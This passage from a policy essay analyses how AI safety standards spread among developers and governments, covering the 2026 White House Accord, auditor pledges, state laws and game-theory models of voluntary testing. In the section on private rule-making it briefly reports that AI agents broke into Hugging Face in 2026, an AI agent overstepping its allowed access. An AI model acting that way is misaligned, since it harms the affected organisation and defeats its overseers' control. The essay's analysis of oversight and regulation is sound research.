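Investors may have mattered too. Anthropic had confidentially filed draft papers for a public share offering, and some readers took the essay for marketing. Giving METR the right to publish unflattering findings would be risky marketing just before a share sale, though it could also reassure investors. Neither kind of rivalry explains Nvidia's signature well, since its main business is selling chips to the other companies.

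Fear of regulation plausibly motivated some of the six. California had just passed its auditor laws, Illinois had made audits compulsory from 2028, and the Frontier Act in Congress includes independent evaluation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes regulators, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs as increasingly aggressive, and notes that the signatories accepted only that legislation might make sense "over time". *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the signing, welcomed the choice to work with the companies instead of regulating them.

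Fear of regulation cannot explain Anthropic's pledge, because Amodei asked governments in his November essay to pass a law requiring audits and embedded evaluators. It would be easier to establish as a motive for the other companies if their lobbyists began citing the Accord as a reason to reject the Frontier Act. Voluntary cooperation also carries a legal risk. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, and regular meetings to set common standards could strengthen their claims.

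Presidential pressure best explains why the number of companies pledging to hire outside auditors grew from two to six. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made the promise at the White House on the same day and in the same words, and the December deadlines followed a meeting with officials. The administration already had a way to reach them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that in early August it had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others about a voluntary framework for frontier models.

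The evidence that the president imposed this particular policy is weaker. Simmons and colleagues would ask whether the powerful party wanted it, and Trump had rejected a slowdown and preferred self-policing. The text he endorsed had no penalties, and the companies could accept much of it without changing course. Influence probably ran in both directions. Companies gave the White House a model of oversight they could accept, and the White House gave slower companies a reason to sign and later a date.

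The contracts due on 31 December should help distinguish between these explanations. Companies that signed mainly to please the president have little reason to hire early, pay for more than a short audit or let the auditor publish. If rivalry is the reason, developers that recruit from the same pool as Anthropic should offer terms like METR's and advertise them. Outsiders can compare the contracts only if the companies disclose whom they hired and on what terms, which they are not required to do.

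## What differs when companies rather than governments spread a standard

Companies and governments both appear in nearly all of the eight cases, often at different stages. In the table, "wide adoption" means that most of the intended organisations have taken up a standard. The numbered steps come from the adoption scale, where 1 is a public statement, 2 a written policy, 3 actual practice and 4 an outside check.

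| Standard | Origin | Carriers | Main mechanism | Time to wide adoption | Highest step reached | Terms weakened later? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier safety frameworks | METR's concept, Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Published texts, METR, the Seoul summit | Emulation, then pressure from governments | 27 months to 12 of 20 Seoul signatories | 4 at Anthropic, for some reports | Yes, most clearly by Anthropic |
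| AI institutes' testing guide | US and UK government researchers | The institutes' staff and shared software | Professional ties | 20 months from the network's launch | 3, in joint tests | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework | ISO/IEC committee and a US agency, 2023 | Certifiers, consultants, buyers, state laws | Competition for customers | Not reached for certificates after three years | 4, for management procedures only | No, but the Trump administration wants cuts to NIST's text |
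| EU Code of Practice and standards | Thirteen independent experts (the Code), 2025 | European Commission | Coercion, with a choice of routes | At most 17 months to 7 of 12 developers with frameworks | 2 in public view; the regulator is asking about practice | Not the Code, but the EU postponed its high-risk duties |
| China's content test | Regulator and standards committee, 2023 | Cyberspace Administration of China | Coercion | 302 services after 16 months; share unknown | 4, but the regulator publishes no scores | No |
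| Rules for evaluators | Developers, evaluators and researchers, 2025–26 | OpenAI, evaluators | Too early to tell | Not reached | 3, in a few reviews | No |
| State laws | California, 2025 | Legislators reusing the text | Emulation between states, coercion of companies | Not reached; three states in ten months | 2; Illinois requires 4 from 2028 | Before the texts became final |
| Pledge to hire outside auditors | Anthropic, 2026 | Rival developers, then the White House | Competition, then presidential pressure | 17 days to six companies | 3 at Anthropic, 1 elsewhere | Yes, between the pledge and the Accord |

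Companies mostly weakened their rules after adopting them, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause. Legislators mostly weakened theirs before passing them. California and New York, for example, removed audits and cut fines during negotiations. This difference makes sense because a company can rewrite its policy whenever its leaders agree, while a legislature has to pass another act. But a government can also retreat after passing a law, as the European Union did with its duties for high-risk AI systems.

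The promise to allow outside audits spread faster than any other standard in the table, but it is among the least put into practice. Promises are easy to copy, and six companies made this one within 17 days, but so far only Anthropic is known to have let an auditor in.

The eight cases probably make company standards seem to spread more easily than they do. A failed bill such as SB 1047 leaves a public record, but if a developer tries a testing rule that no rival copies, outsiders may never hear of it.

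### What moves companies

The evidence that companies adopt standards to compete for customers is strongest for ISO/IEC 42001. Amazon and Anthropic both sell to large businesses that ask suppliers for such certificates, and research on ISO 14001 found similar pressure from customers. But none of the cases includes a buyer who chose or dropped an AI developer because of a certificate. The evidence is even weaker for frontier safety frameworks. The developers with the most detailed policies also have some of the best models, so one cannot tell from their sales whether buyers care about the policies.

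Developers also compete for researchers. Amodei claims that recruits made rivals more interested in Anthropic's practices. His claim would be stronger if a rival's managers confirmed it.

Links through shared evaluators are easier to document. METR has written example frameworks for developers, SaferAI helped G42 with its framework, and four people worked on both AEF-1 and *Frontier AI Auditing*. These links show that the same specialists advised several organisations, but not that the advice caused adoption, since a company may call in an adviser after it has decided to write a policy.

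The evidence that standards spread through staff who change jobs is weaker. AVERI's founder came from OpenAI, but he took his knowledge from a developer to an evaluator, not to another developer. None of the cases includes a clause in one developer's policy that can be traced to an employee hired from another. Tracing one would require hiring dates and early drafts, which companies rarely publish.

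Liability gives companies a reason to adopt standards, but there is no sign yet that it has changed much. Colorado and Texas offer legal protection to companies that follow recognised frameworks, and California's SB 813 makes certain audits relevant in court. Insurers could add to the pressure, though this is still a forecast. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes growing concern that AI risks go well beyond what insurers anticipated when they wrote most companies' policies, and urges governments to settle insurers' requests to exclude such risks. If insurers exclude them, a developer will have to carry the risk itself or buy special cover, and the seller may ask for an audit.

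Companies' wish to shape law is well documented. Anthropic supported SB 53, for example, and Chinese developers helped draft their own test. It is harder to prove that a company wants to prevent law, because it gains nothing by admitting this. At least one signatory of the White House Accord, Anthropic, was asking for a law, although the Accord looks like an attempt to prevent one.

### What moves governments and the companies they regulate

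Legal requirements have the clearest effects, as the contrast between China's compulsory test and the Seoul promise showed. However, governments can enforce only what is written into the law, and China's test leaves out the most severe risks.

Governments have power over companies that want to sell in their markets. This power explains compliance within China and the EU much better than the spread of their rules elsewhere, since early evidence for a Brussels Effect in frontier testing is weak.

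Purchasing has had little visible effect beyond California's use of NIST's framework in its buying guidelines. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that governments could refuse to buy AI for health or defence unless the developer had passed an audit at a stated level of assurance. It adds that even strict purchasing rules are unlikely to deal fully with the risks of frontier AI.

The strongest textual evidence of imitation in any of the cases is a drafting slip shared by two governments, Illinois and New York. The states can hardly have been learning from results, because California's law had been in force for only six months when Illinois adopted most of its wording, which was too soon to tell whether it reduced any risk.

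The overlap between the signatories of the two international calls of autumn 2026 does not show that governments influenced one another, because governments that already agreed would have signed both anyway.

### Why a company may not test alone

An example with two imaginary developers shows why voluntary testing may fail even when both want it to succeed. Each decides whether to run full safety tests before a release, without knowing what the other will do. If both test, each gets 1. If only one tests, it loses time and customers and gets −2, while its rival gets 2. If neither tests, both get 0. The numbers are invented, and a unit could stand for any sum of money.

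If its rival tests, a developer gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping the tests. If the rival skips them, the developer gets −2 by testing and 0 by skipping. Skipping gives the better result either way, so both developers skip and get 0, although each would have gotten 1 if both had tested.

A government can change this by fining any developer that skips the tests:

| Fine | Rival tests: payoff for testing / skipping | Rival skips: payoff for testing / skipping | Stable outcome |
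|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 2 | −2 / 0 | Both skip |
| 1.5 | 1 / 0.5 | −2 / −1.5 | Both test, or both skip |
| 2.5 | 1 / −0.5 | −2 / −2.5 | Both test |

An outcome is stable if neither developer would gain by changing only its own choice. With a fine of 1.5, two outcomes are stable. If both developers test, either one's payoff would drop from 1 to 0.5 if it skipped testing. If both skip and pay the fine, either one's payoff would drop from −1.5 to −2 if it tested alone. Both outcomes are stable for any fine between 1 and 2. Testing is the better choice whatever the rival does if the fine is above 2, and skipping is if the fine is below 1.

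When the fine is between 1 and 2, each developer's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a fine of 1.5, a developer does better by testing if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test. With a fine of 1.8, it does better by testing if it thinks the chance is more than one in five. An outside auditor whose findings both companies believed could therefore have the same effect as a higher fine. This is close to Amodei's reason for wanting evaluators inside every developer.

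A fine's effect depends on how much a company expects to pay. If the regulator catches half of the companies that skip testing, the official fine has to exceed 4 units before testing is always the better choice. If a unit were worth $10 million, California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be a tenth of a unit, far too little to matter by itself. The EU's maximum of 3 percent of sales could be large enough for a big developer, if the Commission is willing to impose it.

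Rewards can replace fines. If a customer offered a contract worth 2.5 units to any developer that tested, testing would become the best choice without any law. Testing can also become the better choice when the same two developers face the decision at every release. If each stops testing for good once the other has skipped, a developer that skips gets 2 units now and 0 from every later release, while one that keeps testing gets 1 from each release. Testing is then worth more if the developer values each release more than half as much as the one before it. But this works only if each developer can see whether the other tested, and with a dozen developers, one that skipped could lead all of them to stop testing.

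Nobody knows the real payoffs, but *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that frontier companies face a coordination problem, because one company's safety measures work less well if others lack comparable protection. It proposes thresholds that outsiders could compare and audit now and that an oversight body could enforce later. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic also blamed a collective action problem when it dropped its promise to pause. But Anthropic kept testing its models, and the leading developers had been testing theirs before any law required it. The payoffs above may therefore describe pausing, which can put a company behind its competitors, better than they describe testing.

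### The 2023 White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised, among other things, to have testers attack their models, protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish what their models can and cannot do.

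In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked what the 16 signatories had done to meet their commitments by the end of 2024. The team divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and counted only evidence the companies had published themselves. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team discussed the rest.

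| Group | Average share of indicators met |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53.3% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum | 74.4% |
| Ten other companies | 40.7% |
| Seven companies that signed in July 2023 | 69.0% |
| Eight companies that signed in September 2023 | 44.6% |

OpenAI scored highest at 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last at 13.3 percent. The gap between early and late signatories is largely the same as the gap between Forum members and others, since the first seven signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection, which scored 36.7 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' existing practices were closer to the commitments, in which case those companies may have promised what they were already doing.

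All 16 companies met the indicator on reporting their models' capabilities, which also helps them advertise. Eleven scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results, but only the lower figure fits its other numbers. The remaining five companies each scored at most two of three points, so the average could not exceed 21 percent. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

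A company that scored zero may still have kept its commitment. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason not to disclose how it protects its model weights. Some high scores also mean little. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated content, but half of them made no audio or image models and so passed automatically. The scoring was also generous where a commitment was vaguely worded. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

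Wang and colleagues recommend that commitments be precise, fit each company's role, and let the public verify them, for instance through a report after six months. Five signatories of the 2023 commitments also signed the White House Accord of 2026. Unlike those commitments, the Accord includes dates, but it still requires no public report. A six-month report on the Accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

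### Research on private rule-making

Political scientists studied private rules for years before AI developers wrote theirs. In *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011), Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli summarised their book *New Global Rulers*. They surveyed more than 2,000 firms and conducted over 200 interviews about ISO, IEC and the board that writes international accounting rules. They found that committee work is highly political, though participants argue in technical language. A country's economic power mattered less than how well its firms and standards bodies were organised at home. Those that learned of a planned standard early and took a common position usually won. American interests tended to prevail in accounting, and European interests in product standards.

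This helps explain ISO/IEC 42001 and its companion standard for certifiers, where only national bodies vote and certifiers had access from the start. It explains much less about frontier safety frameworks, because Anthropic didn't need anyone's vote. The way the institutes' guide came about resembles the finding about arriving early, since NIST had a draft ready when the other governments needed one. But the resemblance is limited because the network is a group of public bodies.

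The political scientist Jessica Green distinguishes two kinds of private authority in an article for The Regulatory Review about her 2014 book. Under delegated authority, governments hand a task to private actors, as when they let private firms monitor carbon offset projects under the Kyoto Protocol. Under entrepreneurial authority, private actors write a rule themselves and persuade others to follow it. Her example is the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a method for measuring companies' emissions that two non-governmental organisations created. Delegation tends to occur when powerful states agree and a strong international institution can supervise the work, while entrepreneurial authority tends to arise when states disagree or the institution is weak.

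AI fits this pattern well. The European Union, whose Commission can supervise the work, delegated the writing of harmonised standards. Worldwide, where the United States and China disagree and no institution is in charge, METR and Anthropic supplied the first frameworks. Unlike the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's creators, who wrote rules for other organisations, Anthropic wrote rules for itself. In *Private Standards in the Climate Regime*, Green attributes the protocol's success partly to benefits that its users wanted. A developer that writes its own rules can ensure that they benefit it, but it can also leave out whatever it finds inconvenient.

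Governments have usually been cautious about giving private rules legal force. In *Blurred Lines*, Green (2016) looked at 41 states whose climate policies allowed carbon offsets and found that only Switzerland, the United States and Canada accepted private offset standards for legal compliance. The other states that used private standards did so in voluntary schemes. States with many active NGOs were the most likely to use private standards, which suggests that campaigners brought the standards into government policy.

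American states went further with AI by passing laws that hold large developers to their own frameworks. This may be because frontier AI had no public alternative like the one carbon markets already had under the Kyoto Protocol.

The closest study of AI is by Auld, Casovan and colleagues (2022), in the *Journal of European Public Policy*. It describes three pathways, in which private actors use their own standards to fend off state regulation, to push the state towards particular rules, or to give it a model for later law. In 2022 the second pathway, pushing for particular rules, dominated AI ethics standards. Two of the four researchers had an interest in the subject because they worked at the Responsible AI Institute, whose certification programme is among the examples of that pathway.

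They also expected three things to disrupt the pattern: growing demands for regulation, dramatic AI failures, and standards for particular sectors and places. One such failure occurred in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and companies then followed more than one pathway. Anthropic asked governments to make its new practice compulsory, while the six signatories of the Accord, including Anthropic, accepted a voluntary version. The pathways therefore describe particular moves better than they describe companies.

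### Do company standards prepare the way for law or stand in its way?

Supporters of private standards argue that governments cannot write good rules for a technology that companies understand better than they do. Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, call private standards the most promising "second-best" approach where practical limits rule out ideal governance. According to Zhang and colleagues, Holden Karnofsky made a related argument for if-then commitments, that developers can try out a rule voluntarily and lawmakers can then use it as a prototype.

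Lawmakers might want to build on a standard that companies already follow, and a failed Canadian bill shows why. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in 2022, left most of its technical content for officials to write later. According to Just Security, critics objected that they could not judge a law whose rules did not exist yet, and the bill died in 2025. California avoided this problem by requiring a kind of document that several developers had already published.

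Company standards gave lawmakers content, but it had not been tested much. When Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, the oldest company framework was two years old and Anthropic had activated its ASL-3 protections only once. Five months later, Anthropic said its own thresholds were ambiguous. This did not undermine SB 53, because the law lets companies define their own thresholds.

Mueller and Yoo defend consensus standards that emerge from open processes with many participants. ISO/IEC 42001 comes closer to such a standard than what the leading developers did. Anthropic, for example, could write and change its policy alone.

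Critics worry about who defines success. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) points out that a formal standard rests on technical knowledge, consensus and recognised experts. Companies and officials often talk about AI evaluations as if they had all three. This gives authority to the companies that sell the models and design many of the tests, and it makes political decisions, such as how much risk is acceptable, look like neutral measurement. The criticism applies less to the institutes' guide because ten governments agreed on it, though a small group of specialists supplied much of the material.

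The European system has a similar problem. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that the AI Act leaves the details to industry even more than EU product law usually does. Just Security usefully proposes checking whether a regulator can use such a rule to judge a company against something other than the company's own choices. China's 90 percent pass rate and the reporting deadlines in the three American states meet this criterion, but a 42001 certificate and the thresholds in SB 53 frameworks do not. The EU Code partly meets it, because it prescribes how to test but lets developers decide how much risk to accept.

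Critics also fear that weak early terms will become permanent. This can happen, but terms written by governments can also last too long. American employers who use AI to select staff still work under federal guidelines from 1978, which officials wrote for paper-and-pencil tests. The narrow definition of a safety incident that three states now share came from lawmakers, not from a developer's framework. And the EU's experts started from company practice but added outside tests before release, so a rule based on weak company practice does not have to be equally weak.

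The most serious criticism of voluntary standards is that they displace law. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments on environmental policy with voters, activists and government officials. When companies offered modest voluntary programmes, all three groups became less likely to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a theoretical study, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

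Companies' frontier safety frameworks did not stop California, New York or Illinois from legislating, and lawmakers in California and New York cited the frameworks as grounds for a law. The frameworks could still have made the laws milder. California's SB 53 requires much less than SB 1047 would have, but industry lobbying and Governor Newsom's own objections would explain the difference just as well.

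*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns that private regulation could limit the growth of the government's own expertise in AI, but says the lasting threat of government action can make private rules more effective. The timing of xAI's final framework is consistent with the second point.

The White House Accord will be a better test of displacement than the frameworks were. Its terms are modest, and its six signatories include most of the leading American developers, which is close to the condition under which Malhotra and colleagues found the strongest effect. The Frontier Act was already before Congress when the companies signed, and what happens to it may show whether the Accord has the same effect on lawmakers.
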